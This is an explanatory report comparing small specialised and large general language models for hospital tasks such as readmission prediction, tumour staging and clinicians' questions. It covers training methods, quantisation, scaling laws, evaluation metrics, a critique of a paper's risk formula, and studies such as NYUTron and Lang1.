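# Small specialised models or large general ones: how to choose AI models for clinical use

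## What do "small", "specialised" and "purpose-matched" mean for a clinical model?

A language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. With enough training, this lets it answer questions, summarise documents and sort them into categories. A hospital can run a fairly small model on its own machines, often after training it for a single job, or pay a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to use a very large one that handles almost any text. Researchers disagree about which should be the normal choice, partly because "small" and "specialised" each cover several properties that need not go together.

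A hospital might want to use AI for three tasks. The first is readmission prediction, which estimates, on the day a patient goes home, how likely they are to be readmitted within 30 days. The output is a number. The second is extracting the tumour stage from thousands of pathology reports for the hospital's cancer registry. Doctors write the stage in a code called TNM, where T describes the tumour itself, N the spread to nearby lymph nodes and M the spread to distant organs. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) sets this task as a form with fixed options. For N, the model picks N0, N1, one of several finer grades or "not reported". It must copy the stage from the report without working it out, so "pT1N0" yields N0. The third task is answering doctors' open questions, such as whether a patient with failing kidneys can stay on a particular drug.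 The output is prose, and the answer may require knowledge from any area of medicine.

### How a model learns, and how a hospital adapts it

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a whole word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training software then adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, and nobody has to label the text. Encoder models such as BERT, which has 110 million parameters, learn by filling in hidden words instead, which suits them to labelling text rather than writing it.

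Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. Shao, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task LLM with LoRA Fine-Tuning for Automated Cancer Staging and Biomarker Extraction*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a general model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on 10,677 breast cancer pathology reports that experts had checked. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Jin, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine*, cite a variant of LoRA that cuts the memory needed for fine-tuning from over 780 GB to 48 GB. *Integrating Large Language Models with Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Treatment* describes a team that used Llama-3-8B on the same kind of report with only a written instruction, an approach known as zero-shot. The same model can therefore be used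 as a general model or fine-tuned into a specialised one for cancer staging.

Developers can also continue a model's training on a large amount of medical text without preparing it for a particular job. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* gives the example of BioBERT, which is BERT with extra training on biomedical papers. A hospital may still have to fine-tune a medical model like this before it does any one job well.

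In retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents, such as clinical guidelines, and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. This suits the doctor's drug question because the model can use a new guideline as soon as someone adds it to the collection. But if the search returns the wrong document, the model may base its answer on it. Some tasks don't need a search. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) put each patient's whole record, up to about 27,000 tokens, into the prompt and asked questions about it.

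Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. It is useful where experts' labels are scarce. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a project that builds histories of mental health patients from hospital notes, ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro over 1,000 admissions, using about 62,000 tokens for each. It then used the results to train open-weight students, whose parameters anyone can download. The project pays for the large model once and can reuse the examples. But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes, and a distilled model can perform poorly outside the material it learned from. In the Finnish study, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B.

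### Fitting a model into a machine

A model can run only if its parameters fit in memory, usually a graphics card's. Developers usually release models with 16 bits per parameter, as Red Hat's *llm quantization guide how to do it and how it helps* (2026) explains. Sixteen bits are two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 GB. Quantisation rounds each parameter to a coarser value that takes fewer bits. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes about 4 GB.

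In use, the model needs more memory than that, because the card must also hold the text it is working on. Saukkoriipi and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B used 15.5 to 22.7 GB at 16 bits and 6.0 to 13.0 GB at 4 bits, depending on the query. Accuracy fell from 79.9% at 16 bits to 72.6% at 4 bits, a large drop for work on patient records.

How much quantisation costs in general is less settled than its popularity suggests. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that at 8 bits none lost more than 1.9% of its score on multiple-choice tests. At 4 bits the worst case was BioMistral-7B, a medical model, which lost 19.7% on a set of Indian medical entrance questions. I would be a weak basis for alarm, though:

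 the score fell from 0.213 to 0.171, and blind guessing among four options gives 0.25, so the model had little to lose. The Finnish results also contradict the idea that 8 bits are always safe. Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 95.3% to 65.1% at 8 bits, yet held 92.1% at 4. Fewer bits ought to do more harm, so the likely culprit is the rounding method and how it suited that model. A hospital therefore has to test the compressed version it means to run.

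### Why size became the default

The habit of choosing the largest model comes from respectable research. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted simple curves to how a model's loss falls as the model grows. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, averaged over all tokens, so lower is better. Developers responded by building larger and larger models.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and summed up the pattern in a formula:

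L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the data. Both penalties shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly.

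The formula implied that developers had made their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on. To check, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computing as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but over four times the text. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found an error in the fitting and corrected the constants to roughly E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2085 and b = 0.366. The corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.07 for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and 1.97 for one with 70 billion parameters trained on the same amount. The typical probability (geometric mean) assigned to the correct next token therefore rises from 12.7% to 13.9%, a modest gain for nearly nine times the parameters.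 Even with unlimited text, the smaller model's loss would fall only to 1.99, so more text cannot fully replace size in this formula.

A prediction of loss is not a prediction about patients, because loss is an average over every token, and the "no" in "no metastasis" counts no more than any other word. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, performance was noisy, stayed flat, jumped suddenly or got worse.

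*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss tracked ability, provided the pre-training data stayed the same. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) saw the same thing in medicine in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*. They trained the Comet models, of up to 1 billion parameters, on the coded records of 118 million patients, and lower loss went with better clinical predictions. But a hospital choosing between models from different companies is comparing models trained on different data, where the link is weakest, so it has to measure how well each model does the job.

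### Scoring the jobs

The usual measure for readmission models is AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who returned above a random patient who did not. Suppose a model predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.3 for two patients who returned, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for three who did not. Pairing each patient who returned with each who did not gives six pairs. The model ranks all of them correctly except 0.3 against 0.5, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random guessing gives 50% on average. Because only the order matters, halving every predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged, even if the new risks were badly wrong.

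A high AUROC is also hard to judge without a comparison. The largest Comet model reached an AUROC of 93% when predicting heart failure within a year of a change in cholesterol treatment, but models trained only for that prediction did better.

The F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the appropriate measure for tumour staging. Suppose 20 of 100 reports record stage T4, and a model marks 25 reports as T4, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its findings that are correct, is 15/25 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of true cases it found, is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 combines them as 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. Plain accuracy would be much higher, at 85%, because it also counts the 70 reports the model correctly left unmarked.

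This gap occurs in practice. *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models* reports 89% accuracy for T-stage in 100 colorectal cancer reports, but an F1 of only 0.57. The staging model of Shao and colleagues had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each category) of 0.976. This higher score doesn't show that their model is much better, because the two teams used different cancers and reports.

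The open question has no such simple score. Medical exam questions are a common substitute, but Jin and colleagues recommend them only for screening out weak models, because clinicians seeing real patients are not given four answers to choose from.

### Four separate choices

No agreed number of parameters divides small models from large ones. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (Garg, Raza and colleagues, 2025) cites one definition of 1 to 20 billion and another of 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest models of the day, and sets its own limit at 7 billion. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (Chen and Varoquaux, 2024) treats size as purely relative, so BERT is small beside an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which is small beside GPT-4. For a hospital, the practical limit is its hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3-30B needed between 15.9 and 20.5 GB in the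 Finnish tests, which fits on a single 24 GB graphics card. This report therefore uses "small" from here on for models with up to about 30 billion parameters.

Specialisation is separate from size and comes in degrees. A general-purpose model learns from broad text, a medical model gets extra training on medical text, and a task-specific model learns from labelled examples of one task or a few. A specialised model can be large. For example, *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes adapting gpt-oss-120b, which has 120 billion parameters, to estimate the chance of events later in a hospital stay.

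A hospital can deploy a model locally, on machines it controls, or rent one by sending text to a provider's machines. Whether the model's parameters are open or closed limits this choice but doesn't determine it, since a hospital can also rent an open-weight model.

| System | Parameters | Training | Weights and access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer staging model | 8 billion | Task-specific | Open base model; local or rented | Shao and colleagues |
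| MedGemma-27B | 27 billion | Medical | Open; ran locally | Saukkoriipi and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | General | Open; ran locally | Saukkoriipi and colleagues |
| Clinical event predictor | 120 billion | Task-specific | Open base model; local or rented | *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* |
| Med-PaLM | 540 billion | Medical | Closed; rented | Jin and colleagues |
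| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | General | Closed; rented | Jin and colleagues |

Medical AI can be large, and Med-PaLM is the clearest example. The colorectal cancer tool with the F1 of 0.57 also had a narrow medical purpose, but it ran on Llama 3.1, a general model with 70 billion parameters. Similarly, the medical purpose of answer services for doctors, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate, does not indicate the size of the underlying model.

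### Purpose-matched, default and sustainable

Size-first selection means taking the most capable model available and expecting it to handle every task. Purpose-matched selection starts from the task and picks the model with the best measured fit, counting privacy and cost as part of that fit. The chosen model can be any size. The doctor's open question might call for a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time. To predict readmission, the hospital might prefer a small model trained on hospital records, such as Lang1. The registry might not need a language model. *Supporting cancer research on real-world data* describes simple text-matching rules for extracting TNM stages. Its authors doubt that machine learning would improve on these rules where the report states the stage, but they expect a trained model to do better where the stage is only implied.

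Calling small specialised models the default means that a hospital should use them unless it has a reason not to. That claim could hold if large models did better on a few tasks, but not if they did better on most. *FIT-SLM-HC* (Williams, 2026) uses "default" more narrowly, for a choice between local and cloud models that a hospital makes separately for each task and repeats as models change.

"Sustainable" often refers to energy and carbon, as it mostly does in Garg and colleagues' work. A hospital needs a wider meaning that also covers whether a model will stay affordable, maintainable and lawful over years. A readmission model that runs on one graphics card may use little electricity and still be unsustainable if the only person who knew how to retrain it has left.

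## Why would a narrow model be safer, and does the argument hold?

The main argument for narrow models in medicine is safety. A wrong answer to the question about the patient with failing kidneys could kill that patient, so a hospital needs to know how often a model is wrong, and about what, before anyone relies on it. The hospital can find this out much more easily when the model does one job.

A model that extracts only the N part of the tumour stage can give only a handful of answers, so testers can collect reports for each one and count the mistakes. If it gets 300 reports right in a row, they can be about 95% confident that its error rate on reports like these is below 1%. A model that erred 1% of the time would get 300 right in a row only about once in 20 tries (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Nobody can draw up a similar test for every question a doctor might ask a general model. *Foundation models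 for generalist medical artificial intelligence* (Moor, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) argues for broad models but accepts that developers cannot foresee all the ways a model might fail when users can invent new tasks on the spot.

Narrow outputs are also easier for clinicians to check. One radiologist can check a label that a model puts on a scan. A broad model might read the scan and a tissue slide together, classify the cancer, recommend a treatment and justify the recommendation with statistics and references. Moor and colleagues expect that checking all this could take a panel of radiologists, pathologists and oncologists.

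Rare diseases together affect an estimated 260 to 440 million people, but each one supplies few examples, which can get lost among those of common conditions in a huge mixed dataset. A team working on one disease can gather the existing cases, check them carefully and make sure they include the patients whom large datasets leave out.

### Wasi's risk formula

Wasi (2026), in *Position*, tried to turn these arguments into a proof. The paper starts from three axioms: errors do far more harm in medicine than elsewhere, medical data are scarce and often conflict, and clinicians can use only models they can interpret. Wasi concludes that general models are "intrinsically unsuited for medical tasks". This is a much stronger claim than that narrow models are easier to test, and it depends on the formulas that connect the axioms to the conclusion.

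For a general model that handles T tasks, Wasi defines risk as

R_general = T(1 − P_general)C

where P is the model's accuracy, so that 1 − P is the share of its answers that are wrong, and C is the cost of one error. A specialist has only one task, which gives

R_special = (1 − P_special)C

Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio

R_general / R_special = T(1 − P_general) / (1 − P_special)

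Wasi lets C, the harm from an error, grow towards infinity because an error can kill a patient, and concludes that the ratio of the two risks grows without bound. But C appears in both risks and cancels, so the ratio stays the same however harmful an error is.

The treatment of T is a bigger problem. Suppose a hospital has ten tasks and 100 cases of each. A general model that is right 95% of the time makes 50 mistakes. Ten specialists that are each right 93% of the time make 70. For the same work, the general model has 50/70, or 0.71 times, the risk. Wasi's ratio is 10 × 0.05/0.07 = 7.1, which makes the general model look seven times as dangerous. The ratio compares the general model's 50 mistakes on ten tasks with one specialist's 7 mistakes on one task, which leaves the other nine tasks undone.

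The number of tasks a model performs is a poor measure of its safety. By that measure, a hospital could make its general model ten times safer by installing ten copies and giving each a single task, even though the same model would still do the same work. The count also depends on how one defines a task. Tumour staging is one task, or three if T, N and M count separately.

The harm done by an error does matter when it differs between tasks, and a single C cannot express that difference. Suppose a mistake on one of the ten tasks does 20 units of harm and a mistake on any other does 1. Suppose also that the specialist for the high-stakes task is right 99% of the time, and that the other accuracies stay the same. The general model's mistakes now do 45 units of harm on the nine ordinary tasks and 100 on the high-stakes one, 145 in all. The specialists' mistakes do 63 + 20 = 83. A hospital would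 do best, at 65, by using the specialist for the high-stakes task and the general model for the rest. These numbers are invented, but they show that high stakes can favour a specialist only if it is more accurate on the high-stakes task.

### Do different tasks get in each other's way?

Wasi's second axiom leads to a claim about variance, a measure of how widely data scatter. The paper takes the variance that a general model faces to be that of all its tasks added together. For two tasks, the rule is

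Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2·Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if X and Y tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A negative covariance reduces the variance of the sum, though Wasi argues that it amplifies the noise, giving the example of genetic markers for Alzheimer's disease that run opposite to markers for cancer. If each task has a variance of 1 and the covariance is −0.5, the variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2(−0.5) = 1, compared with 2 if the covariance were zero. Also, a model doesn't add its tasks together. It learns from each task's examples with their own labels, so the variance of the sum is a poor guide to how hard the learning will be.

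A problem close to the one Wasi describes can occur in training, when two tasks push the same parameter in opposite directions and learning one damages the other. Tasks can also push in the same direction, so that examples of a common disease help the model with a rare one. Developers can find out which happens by training a model on several tasks together and comparing the results with separate training. Lang1's developers fine-tuned it on five tasks jointly.

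Scarce data can be a reason for broader training. *Artificial intelligence in aortic CT angiography*, a review of AI for scans of the body's main artery, describes single-task models as precise but inefficient with data and poor at transferring from one centre to another. As a remedy, it discusses training a model on many unlabelled scans of different kinds and then fine-tuning it with a small number of labelled ones, though the finished model may still do only one job.

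### Can a clinician check the answer?

For the third axiom, Wasi sets interpretability at

I = k/(M·T)

where M is the model's complexity and k is a constant. The paper offers no derivation or measurement to support this, and the formula gives odd results. Take the number of parameters as the complexity. The breast cancer staging model of Shao and colleagues has 8 billion parameters and one job, so M·T is 8 billion. BiomedGPT, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *A generalist vision–language foundation model for diverse biomedical tasks*, built to handle both medical images and text, has 182 million parameters. Even if each of the 25 datasets they fine-tuned it on counts as a task, M·T is only about 4.6 billion. The broad model would be the more interpretable of the two.

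A clinician mostly needs to know whether a particular answer is right, and their ability to check it depends on what they can compare it with. A registry worker can check "N0" against a sentence in the pathology report, whatever the model's size, but a doctor has no record to check a 30% risk of readmission against, even if a tiny single-task model produced it.

Wasi wants specialist models to have built-in explanations, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image or text that most influenced the output. But Wasi also acknowledges that many of these methods are hard to validate or to fit into clinical work. For broad models, Moor and colleagues suggest linking answers to supporting passages in the literature. This seems more useful for the doctor's drug question, since the doctor can read the passage.

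### The viability score

Wasi combines the three axioms in a "biomedical viability score":

S = P·I/R

Wasi's score is higher for models that are accurate and interpretable and carry little risk. Wasi argues that as the cost of an error grows towards infinity, the general model's score falls to zero while the specialist's does not. With fixed accuracies, both scores fall to zero, because the cost is in the denominator of both. The specialist's score stays above zero only because Wasi assumes that its accuracy approaches 100% as the cost rises, but does not assume the same for the general model. A higher cost does not itself make a model more accurate. If errors became 1,000 times as costly, a specialist that was wrong 7% of the time would have to be wrong only 0.007% of the time to keep its score.

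The score also penalises breadth twice, once through risk and once through interpretability. For models of equal size in the ten-task example, a specialist's score is 10 × 10 × (0.93/0.95) × (0.05/0.07), or about 70 times the general model's, even though the specialists make 40% more mistakes. Without the two factors of 10 from these penalties, a specialist's score would be 0.70 times the general model's.

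The remaining premise is that specialists are more accurate at their own task. Wasi says they typically are, but this has to be measured for each task and pair of models. In *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, Dada, Koraş and colleagues compared 12 models that had extra biomedical training with the general models they came from, and 11 of the 12 did worse on clinical tasks. Those models were medical but not task-specific, so the result doesn't refute Wasi's premise, but it does show that you can't infer better performance from a medical label.

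### What a hospital gains from narrow models

Wasi's practical proposal, the "task-first ecosystem", is more convincing than the proof. A hospital would divide its work into modules with one clinical job each, such as grading diabetic eye disease or estimating the risk of sepsis. Each module would have its own data, tests and explanations, and would share its results through standard interfaces. Clinicians would help develop the modules, and developers would audit them for bias against under-represented patients.

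The benefit of narrow models is clearest when one fails, because the hospital can repair and retest it without touching the rest. If one model serves every task, a change that improves tumour staging may also alter its answers about drugs, so the hospital has to repeat all the tests. Moor and colleagues warn similarly that a flaw in a widely used general model will spread to every application built on it.

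General models can have some of this safety too. A hospital can put a general model behind the registry's form, send it only pathology reports and have the software reject any answer that isn't on the list. Testers can then run it on the same 300 reports. Each task needs its own set of tests, whether the hospital uses one model for all of them or a separate model for each. A task-specific encoder has a further advantage, because it can only produce its fixed labels. Staff with access to a general chatbot can easily start using it for tasks it hasn't been tested on.

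The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved mostly narrow AI models, which is evidence against Wasi's further complaint that regulators favour large systems over narrow modules. According to Moor and colleagues, the agency had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for only one or two narrow tasks. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review that found only one cleared product built on a foundation model as of 2025, Aidoc's CARE1. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses.

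### Wasi's case studies

Wasi supports the theory with examples of specialised models outperforming general ones, but several do not match their sources. The paper presents BiomedGPT as a specialist radiology assistant with a 3.8% error rate in its reports, against 6.9% for generic models, but Zhang and colleagues call BiomedGPT a generalist. The 3.8% figure is its error rate when answering questions about images; in written reports, 8.3% of its findings contained critical errors. The 6.9% figure is the share of critical findings that a smaller version of BiomedGPT left out of its reports.

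BiomedGPT, which was trained broadly and then fine-tuned for specific tasks, is still good evidence for small models. It matched or beat the previous best results in 16 of 25 experiments. A radiologist who scored its answers to 52 questions gave it an average of 1.75 out of 2, compared with 1.17 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4V. Fine-tuning probably explains a lot of that lead, since GPT-4V was given only instructions. In a separate test where neither model had been trained for the task, a version of BiomedGPT scored 54.7%, about the same as GPT-4V's 53.0%.

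Another of Wasi's examples is CNS-CLIP, which matches neurosurgical images with captions. Wasi reports that it found the right match among its top five results 48.84% of the time, against 18.03% for the general CLIP model, and says it cut delays during operations. The study's abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, lists tests of information retrieval and image classification but mentions no trial in an operating theatre. It describes CNS-CLIP as a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's general CLIP, so this specialised model was also built from a general one.

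The most striking example is Wasi's claim that a fine-tuned BERT model for sepsis reduced deaths in intensive care. Wasi cites *Large Language Models in Radiology Reporting*, a systematic review of studies in which language models wrote radiology reports. Such a review is not evidence about deaths from sepsis, so the claim should carry no weight unless someone finds its real source.

The paper cites Meerkat-7B, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, because it beat GPT-3.5 by 12% on medical licensing questions. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and newer general models have long outperformed it.

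### The case for breadth

Moor and colleagues, by contrast, expect "generalist medical AI" to largely replace task-specific models. A clinician would describe a new task in plain language, supply any mixture of scans, notes and laboratory results, and get an answer that draws on general medical knowledge. When a hospital bought a new scanner, staff would include a few example images in the prompt instead of retraining the model.

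Their best argument concerns problems a model was not trained to handle. They imagine a surgeon looking through a camera in a patient's bowel who sees a large blood vessel where none should be. It may be an aortoduodenal fistula, a rare and dangerous connection between the aorta and the gut. A general model that had never seen one could still identify the vessel and the camera's location, and suggest the diagnosis because the aorta runs close by. A detector trained on a fixed list of conditions could suggest it only if the fistula was on the list.

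Wasi's risk formula counts only wrong answers on the tasks that a model covers, so it omits this kind of failure, where a patient's problem falls outside all of them. A chest X-ray model that looks only for pneumonia can correctly rule it out and still give no warning of a tumour. The patient with failing kidneys raises a similar difficulty, because the answer may depend on the kidneys, the heart and five other drugs at once, and a set of ten good modules may not include one that assesses these together.

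In 2023 this was a forecast, and Moor and colleagues said that building such a model would take substantial advances. General models have improved enormously since then, but that alone does not show that a general model beats a specialised one on a given ward. Alyakin, Stryker and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few direct trials, described in *Repurposing the scientific literature with vision-language models*. They trained CNS-Obsidian, a neurosurgical model with 34 billion parameters (slightly above the limit for "small" used here), on articles from three specialist journals. For three months, neurosurgery residents at an academic hospital asked for possible diagnoses through a chat window, and the software randomly chose whether CNS-Obsidian or GPT-4o replied.

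CNS-Obsidian's list included the correct diagnosis in 59% of chats and GPT-4o's in 66%. The paper concludes that the specialist model was no worse, but the residents held only 70 chats while the department saw 959 consultations. With so few chats, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 29 points in GPT-4o's favour to 16 points in CNS-Obsidian's. GPT-4o also gave longer lists, which improved its chances of including the right answer. On 950 board-style questions written by people, GPT-4o scored 66% and CNS-Obsidian 47%, though Alyakin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had met some of those questions in training. Even so, the trial gives no reason to think that the specialist model was safer.

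A model that is narrow for a hospital as a whole can also be general within one specialty, such as neuroradiology. *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* (2025) describes NeuroVFM, a model trained on a health system's own brain scans that can handle many kinds of finding. Combined with open-source language models, it wrote radiology reports that experts preferred to those of frontier models and that contained fewer invented findings.

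A hospital can also use both kinds of model on the same case. SmartX Lab's *Towards generalizable AI in medicine via Generalist–Specialist Collaboration* (2026) describes a system in which small specialist models pass their findings to a general medical model, which weighs them against its own knowledge and produces the final diagnosis. This could combine the specialist models' accuracy on familiar conditions with some ability to handle unfamiliar ones. The hospital would have to test the whole system, though, because the general model can override a correct finding from a specialist model.

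## When do small models trained on hospital records beat larger ones?

Small specialised models do best when trained on hospitals' own records, which contain notes and outcomes that AI companies cannot collect from the web. On several tasks, these models have beaten general models hundreds of times their size.

### The first comparisons

In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) tested 12 models, from 220 million parameters to the 175 billion of OpenAI's GPT-3, on three tasks using hospital notes. The tasks were to decide whether a doctor's statement followed from a sentence in the notes, find the answer to a question in a radiology report, and mark the sentences in a discharge summary that dealt with follow-up care. The team fine-tuned most of the smaller models but only prompted GPT-3. The strongest model overall was BioClinRoBERTa, a 345-million-parameter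 encoder pre-trained on clinical notes and biomedical papers. It scored 90.0% on the first task, compared with 80.5% for GPT-3. Its F1 on the radiology questions was 0.76, compared with GPT-3's 0.62, and its macro F1 on the follow-up sentences was 0.71, compared with GPT-3's 0.15.

Much of that last gap comes from how the dataset defines a follow-up sentence. A bare heading such as "Discharge Instructions:" counts as one if the sentence after it does. A fine-tuned model can learn this convention from the labels, but GPT-3 could hardly have inferred it. GPT-3 beat the small clinical models on the radiology questions when those models were fine-tuned on only 49 labelled examples.

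A model's medical knowledge was a poor predictor of how well it did this kind of work. GatorTron, another clinical encoder, scored 10 points lower on US medical licensing questions than PubMedGPT, which is eight times its size. But GatorTron was better at finding answers in radiology reports, with an F1 of 0.76 against 0.70.

In all three tasks, the answer is somewhere in the text. Predicting what will happen to a patient is harder. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, a model built for this purpose at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York. The team pre-trained the 109-million-parameter encoder on 7.25 million of the group's notes and fine-tuned it separately for five tasks. Its AUROC ranged from 78.7% for length of stay to 94.9% for death in hospital.

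NYUTron was also tested live, as few such models are. From January to April 2022, it read each discharge note when the doctor signed it and predicted whether the patient would return within 30 days. The AUROC was 78.7%, close to the 79.9% it had reached on past records. It flagged 2,692 of the 3,271 patients who returned. However, only 20.6% of the patients it flagged came back, so it must have flagged about 13,000 of the 29,286 discharges, or 45%. A hospital could not give extra help to nearly half its patients, so it would have to raise the threshold and miss more of those who return. Six physicians reviewed 100 of the readmissions NYUTron had flagged and judged 27 of them preventable. Nobody acted on the predictions during the trial, so it did not test whether they would help patients.

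### Lang1 and the ReMedE benchmark

The same group then built Lang1, a family of models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*). They pre-trained the models from scratch on 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone's clinical notes mixed with 627 billion tokens of web text. Unlike NYUTron, Lang1 can write text, so one model can answer different questions about a note.

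To test it, the group made a benchmark called ReMedE out of 668,331 notes. The model reads a discharge note to predict readmission within 30 days, or an admission note to predict one of four other things: death in hospital, length of stay, burden of chronic illness, or whether the insurer will at first refuse to pay. The test notes date from 2024, after all the training data, just as a model in clinical use is applied to patients who arrive after it was trained.

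Every task is a multiple-choice question. For readmission, the options are "A. no" and "B. yes". The software estimates each patient's risk by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token. The AUROC is calculated from these risks.

| Model | Parameters | Adaptation to the tasks | Mean AUROC | Range over five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | Full fine-tuning | 85.2% | 76.7–95.9% |
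| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 70 billion | Fine-tuning with LoRA | 80.5% | 70.4–91.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | None (zero-shot) | 72.5% | 60.4–94.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | Full fine-tuning | 72.4% | 64.4–78.8% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | None (zero-shot) | 59.5% | 49.4–69.8% |

Lang1-1B came first on all five tasks, and the 7-billion-parameter version was only marginally better.

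### Why pre-training was not enough

Before fine-tuning, Lang1-1B did about as well as guessing on the five prediction tasks, even though it had learned from billions of words of the hospital's own notes. An earlier version of the same paper (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives its zero-shot scores as 43% to 56%. Tests at intervals during pre-training showed its accuracy on science questions and biomedical abstracts rising steadily, while its predictions about patients stayed near chance. Training it to follow general instructions made no difference, so it was not failing because it misunderstood the question.

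A likely reason is that next-token prediction rewards a model for continuing a note correctly. A discharge note ends when the patient goes home. If she returns three weeks later, her return is recorded in a different document, and nothing in the training connects the two. Pre-training can work better when the data connect such events, as in the coded patient histories used to train the Comet models.

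The finding also covers only the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Lang1. DeepSeek R1, a much larger general model, was not fine-tuned on these tasks either, but it scored between 60.4% and 71.1% on four of them, so it can detect part of the signal.

On the fifth task, predicting death in hospital, DeepSeek R1 reached 94.2%, only 1.7 points behind Lang1-1B. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the warning signs of death appear throughout the medical literature and published case reports that general models learn from. DeepSeek R1 did worst at predicting whether an insurer would refuse a claim, and insurers' habits are not widely described in those sources.

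### What labelled examples add

Lang1-1B performed at about chance level before fine-tuning on labelled notes and ranked first afterwards. Clinical pre-training reduced the number of labels it needed. With 100 labelled discharge notes, it beat Bio-Medical-Llama-3.2-1B, a model of similar size with extra training on published biomedical text, by 17.9 points. With all 362,259 labelled notes, pre-training still added 4.7 points over starting from random parameters.

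NYUTron needed about 10,000 labelled notes to reach an AUROC of 75% for predicting readmission, while a copy without pre-training needed 100,000. Adding more labelled notes helped NYUTron less as the total grew. Going from 100 to 1,000 raised its AUROC by 7.3 points, but going from 10,000 to 392,336 raised it by only 2.2.

Fine-tuning on one outcome can improve a model's predictions of another. Fine-tuning Lang1-1B on readmission alone raised its AUROC for death in hospital from 56% to 84%, but fine-tuning it on insurance refusals lowered that figure to 30%, which is worse than guessing. When the team trained one copy on all five tasks, it scored an average of only 0.4 points lower than five copies trained separately. The general Llama-3.2-1B lost 10.4 points from the same joint training. Wasi's worry that tasks interfere with one another therefore has some basis, but how much they interfere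 depends on the model's earlier training.

### Moving to another hospital

The team also tested Lang1-1B on records from a hospital in Boston. In predicting readmission, the version fine-tuned on New York notes scored 66.4%, and a version fine-tuned on the Boston hospital's own notes scored 67.7%. For death in hospital, the scores were 83.7% and 85.5%. A hospital with no labels of its own could therefore use a model fine-tuned elsewhere and have it perform almost as well as one fine-tuned locally.

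The model will probably be less accurate at another hospital than it was in New York. In Boston, its AUROC for predicting readmission was 66%, about 10 points lower than in New York, and fine-tuning on local data did not make up the difference. The Boston data come from intensive care, where patients differ from those on ordinary wards.

### How fair was the comparison?

Lang1-1B's lead over DeepSeek R1 combines the effects of size, clinical pre-training and labels. Llama 3.2 1B, a general model of about the same size as Lang1-1B, helps to separate them because it was fine-tuned on the same labels. It scored 72.4%, level with DeepSeek R1's 72.5%. Fine-tuning on labels alone therefore made up for a 671-fold difference in size, and clinical pre-training probably accounts for most of the remaining 12.8 points. This is good evidence that labels and clinical text help, but only weakly supports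 the claim that small models are better than large ones, since the largest models were given neither.

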